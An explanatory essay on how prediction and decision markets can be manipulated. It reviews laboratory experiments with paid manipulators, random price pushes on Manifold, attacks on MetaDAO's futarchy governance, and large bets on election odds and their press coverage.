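*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes an experiment showing that tying up traders' money can strongly deter them. Without interest, they put 16.9% of their wealth into long-running markets, compared with 74.9% in short ones. The longer wait made final prices only 0.72 percentage points less accurate, about a tenth of what theory predicted. A market with few traders may therefore stay fairly accurate, but someone like Pork can move its price more easily. Paying interest on the stakes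 would help honest traders in the contractor market, but it would also cover Pork's costs and raise its limit back to 158 times its profit.

Scaling up the payments is a better answer. Under Wang and Pfeiffer's scheme, a 60-cent contract on Pork would come with no refund, and would pay $200 if the toss gave Pork the job and the project succeeded. If the contract is worth 50 cents, Pork loses an average of 10 cents on each one it buys. It can afford total expected losses of $792,000, as before, but it reaches that limit 200 times sooner. Someone who bets against Pork expects a return of 25% instead of 0.125%. But such a bet pays off only about once in 400 times, so honest traders would need to spread their money over a great many markets.

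"Lottery collateral" aims for the same result while keeping the original bets. A provider sells claims that pay $1 only if the toss puts a particular bet into effect. The chance of that is 0.5%, so a claim should cost about half a cent. Traders put up these claims as security instead of cash, so a 40-cent bet against Pork ties up only a fifth of a cent, and the expected return on that money is again 25%. The resulting bets are in effect Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts at one two-hundredth of the size.

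Pork can buy the same cheap claims, and could still back $158 million of bets for $792,000. But here its opponents could match those bets for a similar sum and expect to profit.

The provider must be able to pay when a claim comes due. If a single draw selected one of 200 equal bets, the half-cent payments on all 200 would exactly cover the $1 owed on the selected bet. An organisation that makes only one such decision a year has nothing to pool, so someone would have to keep the full amount in reserve.

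## Experiments with traders paid to mislead

Economists have run laboratory experiments that put real people in much the same position as the imaginary Pork, Inc. The experimenters can pay some traders to push a price or to mislead the people who rely on it. Because they set the true value themselves, they can measure the damage. Manipulators did very little damage in the early experiments but a good deal in later ones, which gave them more money and stronger incentives.

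### Manipulators who changed little

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran one of the early experiments in 2006. They had people trade an asset that was worth one of three amounts. They told each trader one amount that it was not worth. Half the traders were told one wrong amount and half the other, so the group had enough information to identify the true value, but no single trader did. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. Deck, Lin and Porter review this work in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011) and report that the manipulation failed because the other traders allowed for the bias. The manipulators always wanted a higher price, which made their orders easier to discount.

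Oprea and colleagues then added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned more if more observers guessed a target value, which was unrelated to the asset's true value. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were as accurate as before. In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses and several shared the same goal, so each could leave the losing trades to the others.

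Helena Veiga and Marc Vorsatz (2010) used a robot that bought early and sold late, whether or not this was profitable. In some markets where the asset was worth little, the robot raised the average price but had no significant effect on the closing price. In those markets, a decision rule based on the average price would have been easier to manipulate than one based on the closing price.

Hanson goes further and argues that manipulators make prices more accurate. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, he welcomes the prospect of wealthy interest groups trying to sway a market in climate futures. Suppose a manipulator will buy 10,000 contracts at 10 cents more than they are worth. Anyone who spots the error can make $1,000 by selling to the manipulator. If it costs $500 to find out what the contracts are worth, the research is now profitable, and the price may come to reflect facts that nobody would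 otherwise have gathered.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a market in which the other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The manipulator's average target has no effect, because the other traders anticipate and allow for it. Making the target less predictable can improve accuracy, because it raises the profits of people who trade on real information.

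The argument holds only if traders expect manipulation, since they might otherwise assume the manipulator's orders reflect real news. They also need enough money to trade against it, and the market has to pay them when they are right. Decision markets can fail to meet this last requirement. Suppose OldTek's chief executive pushes the "keep" shares up to $52.50 when they are worth $50, while the dismissal shares trade at their correct value of $52. Anyone who sells "keep" shares at $52.50 gains $2.50 on each if the chief executive stays. But if enough people sell to push the price clearly below $52, the board dismisses the chief executive and the market refunds those trades, so the sellers make money only if they fail to correct the decision.

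### One manipulator with a third of the money

Deck and colleagues tried to give the manipulator every advantage. One of them, Porter, had worked on both of the earlier experiments with Hanson and Oprea. Eight traders traded a share that paid 100 units of experimental money if a hidden event was "black" and nothing if it was "white". Each trader saw a clue that pointed to the right colour two times out of three. Forecasters, who could watch but not trade, divided a budget of 100 units between the two colours. For example, putting 85 on black earned 71 if the event was black and 15 if it was white, which suited someone who thought the chance of black was about 80%.

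In 16 of the 20 rounds, one manipulator joined the market. The manipulator knew the colour and had 1,200 units, a third of all the money, while each trader had 300. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters got wrong, so trading losses did not reduce it. It was $6.25 for a round if the forecasters split their budgets evenly and $12.50 if they put everything on the wrong colour. Everyone else knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which rounds.

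The average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate possible from all eight clues when there were no manipulators, and 0.02 when there were. The extra money in the market does not explain the drop, because the correlation was still 0.59 in a separate session where the ordinary traders had that money instead. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing when manipulators were present, and newcomers did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

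The manipulators made money on their trades in almost 70% of the rounds they joined, and the honest traders lost 9% on average, although Hanson's argument implies that honest traders should have profited from the manipulation. The manipulators knew the answer, while a trader with one clue could be only 67% sure of it. The honest traders also had little money to counter the manipulation. They had to set aside enough to cover a payout of 100 on each share they sold, so someone with 300 units could sell at most six shares at a price of 50.

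Trading activity still gave some clues to the truth. Manipulators took part in 57.4% of trades but placed only 22% of the offers to buy and sell, so the balance between the two kinds of offer was still informative. The forecasters who earned most followed those offers and ignored the price. The number of trades also rose from about 16 a round to about 26, which could serve as a warning. But these signs may not last, because manipulators who knew that people were watching the offers could place misleading ones.

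The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one group of eight traders in each condition, so some of the difference could come from which traders were in each group.

### When nobody knows who has a stake

A manipulator can deprive other traders of information even if all the traders reason perfectly. Chen, Gao and colleagues prove this in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, using a model with two traders. In their example, a public health agency uses the market's final forecast of a bad flu season to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine company trades first, an independent expert trades second, and then the market closes.

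Suppose the company's private evidence puts the chance of a bad season at either 60% or 40%. If it convinces the expert that the evidence points to 60%, it gains $300 from extra sales. The market uses a logarithmic scoring rule, in which a forecast's score is $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A company whose evidence points to 40% loses an average of $81 by reporting 60% instead, so it profits from lying if the expert believes the report.

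The company's exaggeration need not distort the final forecast if everyone knows about its stake. A company whose evidence points to 60% can show this by reporting 77%, which costs it $72 on average. With evidence for 40%, the same report would cost $313, more than the $300 it could gain. The expert can therefore infer that a company reporting 77% has evidence for 60% and set the final forecast accordingly, so no information is lost. Chen and colleagues show that such a signal is possible only if the company can afford to exaggerate at least as far with strong evidence as with weak evidence. This condition always holds if the two traders' evidence is independent.

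The signal stops working if the company might have no stake. A company with nothing to gain from vaccine sales would report 60% when its evidence supported 60%. A company with a stake and evidence for 40% can also report 60%, at a cost of $81. The expert cannot tell the two companies apart, so some information is lost even if everyone reasons carefully. This lie would be unprofitable if the stake were less than $81.

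Hanson and Oprea are more optimistic about uncertainty because the traders in their model can profit from information of their own. Only the vaccine company has its evidence, so other traders cannot bring that evidence into the market, however much they would profit from doing so. The traders in Deck's laboratory also could not buy more clues. The result also supports OldTek's rule that the chief executive must trade under their own name, although an anonymous market could not enforce it.

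### Managers who stopped trusting good prices

A market can also fail because people don't trust its prices. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied 14 groups, each with eight traders and four managers. One of three possible states was true, and the traders could again work out which by pooling what they knew. They traded a separate contract on each state for two minutes. The managers saw the prices and then voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, and either of the others lost them 400. The status quo earned a safe 100, so it made sense for managers to vote for a policy only if they were more than 62.5% confident in it.

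In eight of the 14 rounds, two of the traders stood to gain 1,000 units if the managers adopted a particular wrong policy. In half the groups, everyone knew which rounds these were. In the rest, the managers and honest traders knew only that each round had a 50% chance of including manipulators.

| Condition | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Right policy won |
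|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew it | 92.9% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| No manipulators, but managers were unsure | 95.2% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew it | 75% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Manipulators, but managers were unsure | 68% | 58.0% | 42.9% |

Suspicion alone was expensive. When managers wrongly feared manipulation, prices were as reliable as ever, but a quarter of the votes went against them or for the status quo. Across all the votes in these rounds, the average vote was worth 237 units, while always following the highest price would have earned 374. (With only seven groups in each condition, the fall in right policies from 92.9% to 76.2% is not quite statistically significant, but the rise in votes for the status quo is.)

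When manipulators were present, the average vote was worth less than 100 units, so the managers would have done better to ignore the market and keep the status quo. They would have done better still to follow the highest price, which was still right more than half the time. The managers had some reason for caution, because in five of the 14 groups the status quo was the better choice in rounds with manipulators.

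A rumour of manipulation could therefore be enough to prevent a change, even if nobody moves the price. A rule binding managers to follow the price would protect against this, and in this experiment it would have produced better decisions than the managers' own judgement. But the manipulators might have tried harder to move the price if they had known that it alone would decide.

### When the price decides automatically

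A binding rule also gives an expert the same reason to lie as in the solar-or-wind market, where talking down the better option lets the expert profit from correcting the forecast for the worse one. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people do this. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and rejected nearly half for failing a test on the rules. Each participant traded in two markets, one on whether a ball drawn from urn A would be black and one on whether a ball drawn from urn B would be. Each urn held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black, and the participants knew which. A computer then chose an urn and drew a ball from it, and bets on the other urn were void.

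In about half of the rounds, a participant could earn more by getting the worse urn chosen, even though nobody had an outside stake. Lying paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone. The worse urn had the higher price 21.8% of the time when the computer always chose the urn with the higher price, and 17.4% of the time when it drew from both urns, so that nobody had a reason to lie. Lying therefore accounts for only about four percentage points, and most of the errors were probably ordinary mistakes. The researchers admit that in trial runs they felt tempted to trade honestly, even though they knew how to profit from lying.

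They also tried a rule that made the computer more likely, but not certain, to choose the urn with the higher price. People lied about as much as before, and the computer chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time. This isn't a fair test of the proposal by Chen, Kash and colleagues to make some choices at random, because their proposal also requires dividing each payment by the probability of the choice, and Teschner and colleagues describe no such adjustment. The rule also involved far more randomness than the 1% chance in the solar-or-wind example.

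In the second experiment, participants traded in pairs, and the researchers found no sign of lying. They conclude that adding another trader eliminates manipulation, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in the first experiment. There, people traded alone, and the chance to profit from a lie added 5.7 points to the combined error in the two prices. Among pairs, the estimate was −0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

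Someone who trades at the last moment also has less to fear from a rival. The American Civics Exchange, which awarded cash prizes based on its prices at a monthly deadline, found traders manipulating prices just before the market froze. It then began closing the market at a random, unannounced time on the final day.

### Pushing 817 prices at random

Laboratory markets last for minutes, while a real decision may depend on prices over several weeks. A few researchers have placed arbitrary bets in real markets to see how long the effects last. In 1998, Colin Camerer reported that he had placed large racetrack bets and cancelled them after about 12 minutes. Their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election, and concluded that prices in those markets soon recover from such attacks.

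Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, found that pushing a market's price could still affect it months later. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets on Manifold, the site that hosted the coin experiment. None of these markets decided a policy. The researchers randomly pushed each market's price up by five percentage points, pushed it down by five or left it alone. Manifold used play money that people could convert into charitable donations, and no push cost more than about $2.

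Rasooly and Rozzi pushed some markets up and others down, which opened a gap of about 10 points between the two groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. A time-weighted average would be a weak defence against pushes like these, because most of the original push would show up in a week's average.

The false prices probably lasted for two reasons. Traders who notice an error may not want to risk enough money to correct it. In the researchers' simulation of 11 cautious traders with different beliefs, the price recovered by only about 40%. Traders may also treat the price as evidence and move their own beliefs toward it. If they adopt it completely, the price never recovers.

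The differences between markets fit this account. Manifold's prices recovered by 47% in a week when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which gave traders another number to compare, and by 23% when it didn't. Prices recovered by 33% in markets with more traders than the median and by 17% in the rest. But neither difference is statistically conclusive, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

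The effect also appeared in markets with real money. When Manifold introduced markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed 110 of them up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were busier, but a gap remained on each of the six days for which they had full data.

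These results don't refute Hanson and Oprea, whose traders expect a manipulator and can profit by opposing one. Nobody had warned Manifold's users, and they had little to gain from correcting a five-point error in a market with 27 traders. But real manipulators would also prefer to go unnoticed, and a small push could change a decision if the price is already close to the threshold.

The experiment does not show what would happen in markets with millions of dollars at stake, such as those on US presidential elections. More people watch those markets, which should help prices recover faster. But Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a price push of the same size could last longer there, because it would take more money to reverse and other traders might mistake such an expensive bet for one based on inside knowledge.

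## MetaDAO and a treasury governed by prices

The laboratory traders played for small prizes, but MetaDAO has let the same kind of market control real funds since November 2023. It is a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which means its members hold tokens instead of shares, and software on a blockchain (here Solana) holds the money and carries out decisions. Its pseudonymous founder, Proph3t, came across futarchy in a YouTube video, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government*.

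MetaDAO aims to raise the price of its own token, META. Each proposal gets two conditional markets in META, a pass market and a fail market. If the average price in the pass market is higher by a set margin, the software adopts the proposal.

### One proposal from deposit to payment

Suppose a developer submits a proposal asking for $100,000 to build a new feature while META trades at $50. Anyone can submit such a proposal, and it includes the exact instruction that would send the money.

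A trader deposits $100 in USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The software locks the deposit and gives the trader 100 pass-dollars and 100 fail-dollars. The trader thinks the feature would make META worth $56, sees it trading at $52 in the pass market, and spends the pass-dollars on 1.92 pass-META. If the proposal passes, these become 1.92 real META, worth about $108 if the trader is right, and the fail-dollars become worthless. If it fails, the pass-META become worthless and the fail-dollars turn back into $100. This refunds the trader without reversing a transaction, which a blockchain doesn't allow.

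The contracts pay out in META, so nobody has to judge whether the feature succeeded. The trader's profit depends on what META sells for afterwards.

Helius' *Futarchy and Governance* describes the rules in early 2024, when trading lasted ten days and the margin was 5%. If META averaged $50 in the fail market, it had to average more than $52.50 in the pass market for a proposal to pass. Anyone could then trigger the software's payment to the developer. Reflexivity Research's *MetaDAO Overview* gives a later default of three days and says that each organisation using the system chooses its own margin. Proph3t favours short trading periods because they leave less time for unrelated news to affect the prices, but they also give opponents less time to notice a bad proposal.

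In the first version, traders posted their own offers to buy and sell, but there were too few offers. MetaDAO replaced this system in 2024 with an automated market maker, a pool of META and dollars that always quotes a price. *Proposal CLOB to AMM*, which argued for the change, called it a major improvement but "not a perfect solution".

The price in a small pool is still easy to move. The product of the pool's token and dollar amounts stays constant, so the token price rises with the square of the dollar amount. If the pool holds $100,000 in dollars, a buyer can raise the price by 5% for about $2,470 (because √1.05 is about 1.0247). The tokens the buyer receives are worth only about $60 less than that, so the push becomes expensive only if other traders respond by selling.

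Software errors could let someone bypass the prices. *Security Peer Review* (Reith and Slusallek, 2024), an audit that MetaDAO commissioned, found that one proposal could settle the bets on another, regardless of what traders thought of that other proposal. The developers fixed this but accepted the risk of a second flaw. The average keeps running after the official end until somebody triggers the last step. Suppose a proposal needs a 5% lead and has averaged 4.9% after three days. A 12.2% lead for one more hour would pass it. Opponents who are paying attention can prevent this by triggering the last step at once.

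### Ben Hawkins's $250,000

In early 2024 Ben Hawkins, who had missed MetaDAO's first fundraising round, offered $50,000 for 1,500 new META, or $33.33 each. The market price was $55 to $60, so he stood to gain between $32,500 and $40,000. To get the proposal through, he bid up the price in the pass market.

Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* summarises a podcast interview in which Proph3t described the attempt. By his account, Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to manipulate the markets and bid about twice the current price for META. Other traders sold to him, expecting to buy back at a lower price, and the proposal failed.

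"Spent" is misleading, because any money he used in the pass market came back to him when the proposal failed. Helius writes that he "committed" more than $250,000, but none of these accounts lists his trades, so it is unclear how much he used. If he had put the full $250,000 into META at twice its value and the proposal had passed, he would have lost about $125,000 on those tokens and gained at most $40,000 on the others. He may have been more interested in testing the system than in making money, since he called his account of the episode a stress test.

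Proph3t also had a reason to present the episode as a victory, because MetaDAO was about to start selling futarchy as a service to other organisations. MetaDAO repeats the story in an FAQ for prospective clients, where it also concedes that anyone with enough capital can pass or fail any proposal, though an unpopular one will cost more to pass.

The failure of Hawkins's second bid, a few weeks later, is little evidence that the market can resist manipulation, although Helius counts it as further evidence that influence and wealth could not sway the market. *Proposal 8*, by Hawkins and 0xNallok, offered $100,000 for META at the higher of $200 and the average price in the pass market. META was trading at about $696, so Hawkins would probably have paid close to the market price and received about 140 tokens. Pushing up the pass market would have made his own purchase more expensive.

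### Bigger decisions, and people behind the software

Traders have continued to reject discounted sales of META. They turned down a $6 million sale to two venture capital firms at a discount of about 30%, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. A co-founder of one of the firms conceded that the discount was too large but argued that posting the terms of a specific deal was the wrong approach. In October 2025 traders approved a broader proposal to sell up to two million META privately, with disclosure within 24 hours. The sales raised $10 million, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

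Discount sales are easy to judge because anyone can compare the offer with the market price. Other proposals are harder, and few people may be trying to judge them. ChainCatcher's *The proposal of the Solana ecological governance experimental project MetaDAO* (2024) records that 53 traders decided whether to exchange $150,000 of the treasury for another currency, and that they rejected the proposal.

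Ranger Finance, a trading company, had raised money through MetaDAO and accepted its rules. On 3 March 2026, some holders of Ranger's token proposed liquidating its treasury, alleging that the company had misstated its 2025 revenue to attract investors. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Liquidation Divides Opinions on Futarchic Markets* reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading and that $5.04 million was withdrawn from the treasury and trading pool for distribution to holders. Ranger later closed, and SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down* (2026) reports that the company partly blamed the liquidation, along with a later attack on another platform, Drift.

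Supporters saw the liquidation as protection for investors, while critics saw it as impatient traders destroying a young company. The vote does not show whether the allegation was true. If a token trades for less than its share of the treasury's cash, holders can gain from liquidation even if the managers have done nothing wrong.

A dispute over Zinc, another project that had raised money through MetaDAO, showed that much can depend on details a price doesn't settle. In June 2026, holders of Zinc's token, ZKFG, approved a buyout that nobody carried out. The proposal didn't provide for securing the buyer's money, its terms on intellectual property were unclear, and its software instructions were invalid. A second version would have barred new proposals about Zinc for 90 days if the money didn't arrive. Zinc objected and entered private talks with MetaDAO, according to Solana Compass' *ZINC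 Blocks MetaDAO Buyout Proposal as Governance Dispute Heads to Private Talks*.

The third version passed on 20 June. A group holding about 65% of the circulating tokens submitted it with Zinc's founder, and a MetaDAO co-founder reviewed it. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO's Futarchy Just Executed Its First Onchain Take-Private as ZKFG-008 Passes* (2026) gives closing prices of $0.1614 in the pass market and $0.1545 in the fail market.

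The pass price is odd, because holders would get only $0.15 for each token if the buyout went through. Buyers may have expected a share of any leftover funds, or thought the token would be worth more if the buyer failed to pay. Someone may also have overpaid to get the proposal adopted. The closing prices are consistent with any of these explanations. The group with 65% of the tokens wanted the buyout, so any opposition from existing holders had to come from the other 35%.

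### The cost of passing a bad proposal

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a 2026 post on an Ethereum research forum, calculates when overwhelming such opposition is profitable. In one hypothetical example, a consultant asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. The DAO's token would be worth $1.00 if the proposal failed and $0.98 if it passed. The rule requires a 2% margin, so the consultant has to hold the pass price at $1.02 by buying every token offered below that price.

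The consultant overpays by $0.04 per token, so if opponents sell 10 million tokens, the consultant overpays by $400,000 and still gains $600,000. The attack loses money only if opponents sell more than 25 million tokens ($1 million ÷ $0.04). If the proposal fails, the trades are void and the consultant loses only the cost of submitting it.

The consultant does need a lot of capital. Buying 10 million tokens takes $10.2 million, although the tokens would still be worth $9.8 million afterwards. The opponents need even more relative to the size of the organisation. If the holders lose only the $1 million payment, a 2% fall means the organisation is worth $50 million and has 50 million tokens, and opponents would have to sell half of them.

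More generally, suppose the proposal takes a fraction b of the organisation's value and the margin is m. The attack is profitable until opponents sell a fraction b/(b + m) of all the tokens. If b and m are both 2%, that fraction is one half. Raising the margin to 5%, as in MetaDAO's early rules, lowers the fraction to 29%, but also blocks proposals that would raise the token's value by less than 5%.

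Many holders who dislike the proposal may not sell. Selling in the pass market means giving up the token if the proposal passes, and someone who thinks the token is worth $1.20 won't sell at $1.02 just to oppose a small loss. The post calls this "bag-holder extraction". It works best for slightly harmful proposals, because a very harmful one would persuade more people to sell.

The post gives too little weight to a simple response, which Proph3t says traders used against Hawkins. A holder can sell at $1.02 and buy back at $0.98 after the proposal passes, making 4 cents and still owning the token, so the trade should appeal even to an optimist. The risk is that the price won't fall, perhaps because the consultant keeps buying or turns out to be useful. Many holders might reasonably decide that 4 cents isn't worth that risk on a volatile token.

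Short selling would let people who own no tokens oppose the proposal too. They could sell tokens at $1.02, to be delivered only if the proposal passes, and expect to buy them for $0.98. This would increase the money available to correct the price, but short sellers would face the same danger as holders and lose more if they bet more.

### Optional work and missing details

A dishonest proposer can also wait to see how strong the opposition is. In another example from the post, someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership with a digital wallet company. The work would cost the proposer $180,000 and would make the token worth $1.02, just enough for the proposal to pass. Without it, the token would be worth $0.99. The proposer holds the pass price at $1.02 and decides later whether to deliver.

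If opponents sell 4 million tokens, a proposer who skips the work overpays by 3 cents on each, or $120,000 in total. Doing the work would cost more, so the proposer skips it and keeps $180,000. If opponents sell 10 million tokens, skipping the work would cost $300,000, so the proposer does it. The tokens are then worth what the proposer paid, and the proposer makes the same $120,000 profit as an honest contractor.

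The proposer switches to delivering at 6 million tokens. Below that, the DAO pays and gets nothing in return. If traders who recognise the scheme sell enough to make the proposer deliver, they also remove their own profit.

A legal contract helps only if it requires the work. The proposer could write terms that make delivery optional, then comply with them without delivering. A better defence is to have a third party hold the $300,000 in escrow until the work is done, so that the proposer gains nothing by skipping the work. But somebody then has to judge whether the partnership meets the agreed terms, a kind of ruling that MetaDAO's markets otherwise avoid.

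Leaving out details can deter opponents as well. Suppose a proposer wants $750,000 for a trading arrangement worth only $150,000, and says that the partner's name must stay confidential. A sceptic could sell a million tokens at $1.02, which would make $26,000 if the deal is bad but lose $60,000 if the secret partner is valuable. A sceptic who thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad won't sell, because selling would lose $8,400 on average.

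The trade is worthwhile only for someone at least 70% sure that the deal is bad. The secrecy works because good proposers also have a reason to hide details until they have bought tokens cheaply. An organisation could refuse to open a market until the proposer discloses the important terms. That would also limit attempts to exploit decision selection bias by leaving a key detail unsettled until after trading starts.

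### Paying someone not to cause harm

Some proposers can get a proposal passed without trading to move the price, by threatening to harm the DAO if it refuses. In the post's example, a company that supplies trading funds to a DAO asks for a $500,000 renewal that is worth only $100,000. The token would be worth $0.99 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, so the proposal should fail. The company then threatens to withdraw its funds and support if the DAO refuses, which lowers the token's value after a refusal to $0.965. The pass price has to be 2% above the fail price, which is now only $0.9843, so the proposal passes at $0.99.

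Both prices are accurate, so short selling can't help by correcting them. Given the threat, paying is better for holders than refusing. An organisation known never to pay might not receive the threat, but one that always takes the higher-priced option can't commit to refusing.

A commenter replied that traders would take the precedent into account. The commenter trades the token of another DAO, Kleros, and would value it 5% to 10% lower if Kleros accepted a proposal that directly cost it 1% or 2%, because more such demands would probably follow. A 5% discount would defeat the threat in the example, because the pass price would be $0.95 and the company would have to threaten enough damage to push the fail price down to about $0.93.

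The post's author answered that every later proposal would face the same market test, so paying once wouldn't necessarily make the next payment more likely. That is reasonable for an ordinary overpriced contract, but less so for a threat, because other suppliers would learn that threats work. But the author is right that a large enough threat would outweigh any concern about precedent. The threat must also be believable, and a new contractor usually can't do much damage, while an established one may not want to lose future business.

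### What human review gives up

The post concludes that somebody must screen proposals before trading begins, rejecting those with optional delivery, missing details or threats. Its author knows of no other defence that covers all the attacks. But the reviewers could block proposals that threaten their own interests and approve harmful ones they would profit from. If an organisation adopted futarchy so that nobody would have this power, screening would restore some of it.

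MetaDAO already depends on trusted people in other ways. According to one disclosure on Blockworks, all decisions go through the markets, but according to another, a group account can change the underlying software and has some control over how decisions are carried out. MetaDAO's service company directs that account. Reviewers would therefore add to an existing risk, though they would use their power routinely, while the group account might need to act only in an emergency.

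The danger depends on what the reviewers are allowed to judge. They have little room for favouritism if they only check that the instructions work and that the money is in escrow, and those checks would have caught the faults in Zinc's first buyout. The third version named an escrow account that needed two of three signatures to release funds. Extortion is much harder to screen for. A supplier that says it will leave without a renewal may be making a threat or may be unable to afford to stay, and the organisation could lose a partner it needs if a reviewer guesses wrong.

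## Election odds that may influence the election

A great many people see election odds and may act on them, although the odds don't trigger any action automatically the way a price does in MetaDAO's software. Breen's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* reports that in March 2026 Eric Swalwell, then a candidate for governor of California, told a forum that he was on top of "every predictive market" and promoted a chart of his Kalshi odds. CNN uses Kalshi's odds in its election coverage, and the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* has a partnership with Polymarket.

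Someone who wanted to help a candidate by manipulating the odds would have to move them long enough for people to notice. The odds would then have to change votes, donations, news coverage or decisions about whether to run. There is good evidence that money can move election odds, at least briefly, but much less evidence that the odds influence voters.

### Large bets and their motives

Before the 1999 state election in Berlin, the local headquarters of the Free Democratic Party emailed its members, asking them to buy the party's contracts in a newspaper's election market. In the email, which Andy Hall quotes in *When Predictions Become News*, the headquarters gave the party's price as 4.23% and argued that many citizens mistook such prices for poll results. A party needed 5% of the vote to enter Berlin's parliament, so a higher price might have persuaded people that votes for the party would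 not be wasted. The email makes the motive clear, but it doesn't show that the plan affected the price or the election.

Outsiders usually see only the trades, not who made them or why. On the morning of 23 October 2012, a large order on the betting site Intrade raised Mitt Romney's price in the US presidential race from a little under 41 cents to nearly 49. The price soon fell back, and the media barely noticed. Hall describes the trader as a would-be manipulator, but nobody has confirmed who it was. The trader may have wanted headlines about a tied race, but a careless buyer could have caused the same spike.

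In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026). Some observers suspected an influence campaign. Hall sees little reason to believe this, because the trader had commissioned private polls and seemed to be trying to make money. But someone who placed the same bets to help Trump could have moved the odds just as far.

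A bet can also make news because of its size, whether or not it moves the price. In October 2026 an unidentified trader bet $499,800 on Greg Abbott's re-election as governor of Texas. CNN cited the trade, and Raw Story's *Mystery trader makes nearly $500K bet on MAGA Republican* (2026) reported that analysts called it the largest bet on a single candidate in that year's midterms.

### How much money it takes to keep a price wrong

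Kalshi's general counsel, Rick Heaslip, says that a manipulated price in a busy market "will snap back", leaving the manipulator with a loss (quoted in Levy 2026, *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*). Quieter markets can behave differently, since the effects of the random price pushes on Manifold were still visible after 60 days.

Smart and colleagues simulated a market with 100 ordinary traders and one very rich one. The ordinary traders keep receiving noisy signals about what the contract is really worth, while the rich trader always values it 10 cents too high. Everyone bets more if they have more money or if the price is further from their own estimate. The price therefore settles at the average of all the estimates, weighted by money, and the error is

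price error = rich trader's share of the money × rich trader's valuation error

With 40% of the money, the rich trader raises the price by 4 cents. Smart and colleagues conclude that a trader needs about this share to cause a meaningful error.

The 40% figure depends on the rich trader being wrong by only 10 cents. A manipulator can buy as if victory were certain, which is an error of 50 cents if the candidate's true chance is 50%. By the same formula, a manipulator with a tenth of the money would then move the price by 5 cents.

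Many election markets are also tiny. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) covers 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and finds that 87% held less than $10,000 in August. Somebody who adds $6,700 to a $10,000 market would then have put in 40% of its money. In a real market, other people might add money once the price looked wrong, but the simulation doesn't allow for this.

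When ordinary traders in the simulation moderately copied the market price instead of relying only on their own estimates, the market recovered from a false price almost as quickly. When they relied on the price completely, the error faded more slowly and the price swung back and forth. This is only partly reassuring, because the simulated traders receive independent signals whose errors tend to cancel out, while real traders often read the same polls and can all be wrong together. In the 2026 primary for governor of Wisconsin, both the polls and the markets favoured a candidate who lost.

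Smart and colleagues suggest limiting the size of election bets. The betting site PredictIt capped each trader at $3,500 per market in 2025, while Kalshi advertised in 2024 that individuals could trade up to $7 million per contract and large institutions up to $100 million. A low cap would stop one rich person from dominating a large market, but it would be less effective against a party that asked thousands of members to buy, as the Free Democrats did.

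### The cost of a price that journalists quote

A false price has little influence if nobody repeats it. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) linked 173.7 million trades from 2024 and 2025 to 905 sentences in English-language news that quoted the odds in a particular Polymarket market. It also identified almost 45,000 "dislocations", in which a price moved by at least five percentage points during a burst of unusually one-sided trading. In the three days after a dislocation, journalists quoted that market's odds about 33% more often than in its ordinary weeks.

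Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the cost of moving a price from how far it usually moved per dollar of net buying, excluding the dislocations themselves. For the political markets in which dislocations occurred, the median cost of a five-point move was $15,766. Journalists quoted the odds within a week after only 3.47% of these dislocations. Dividing the cost by that rate gives about $455,000 per citation, roughly the cost of moving 29 such markets so that one could be expected to appear in the news.

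Obscure markets cost less to move, but each press citation costs roughly as much there as in busy markets. Across all topics, a five-point move cost about $5,200 in the least traded fifth of markets and $56,900 in the most traded fifth. Journalists quoted the odds after only 0.55% of moves in the least traded fifth, compared with 6.93% in the most traded, so the cost per citation was between about $0.7 million and $1 million in every fifth. A market's earlier trading volume predicted citations much better than the size of the price move did.

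A manipulator would not lose the whole $455,000, because the money buys contracts that can be sold again. On the other hand, the figure counts citations that would have appeared anyway. In political markets the citation rate rose by about 46% after a dislocation, which suggests that roughly a third of the citations were extra. On that basis, each extra citation would take about $1.4 million of buying. (This is a rough figure, since the 46% covers three days and the 3.47% covers a week.)

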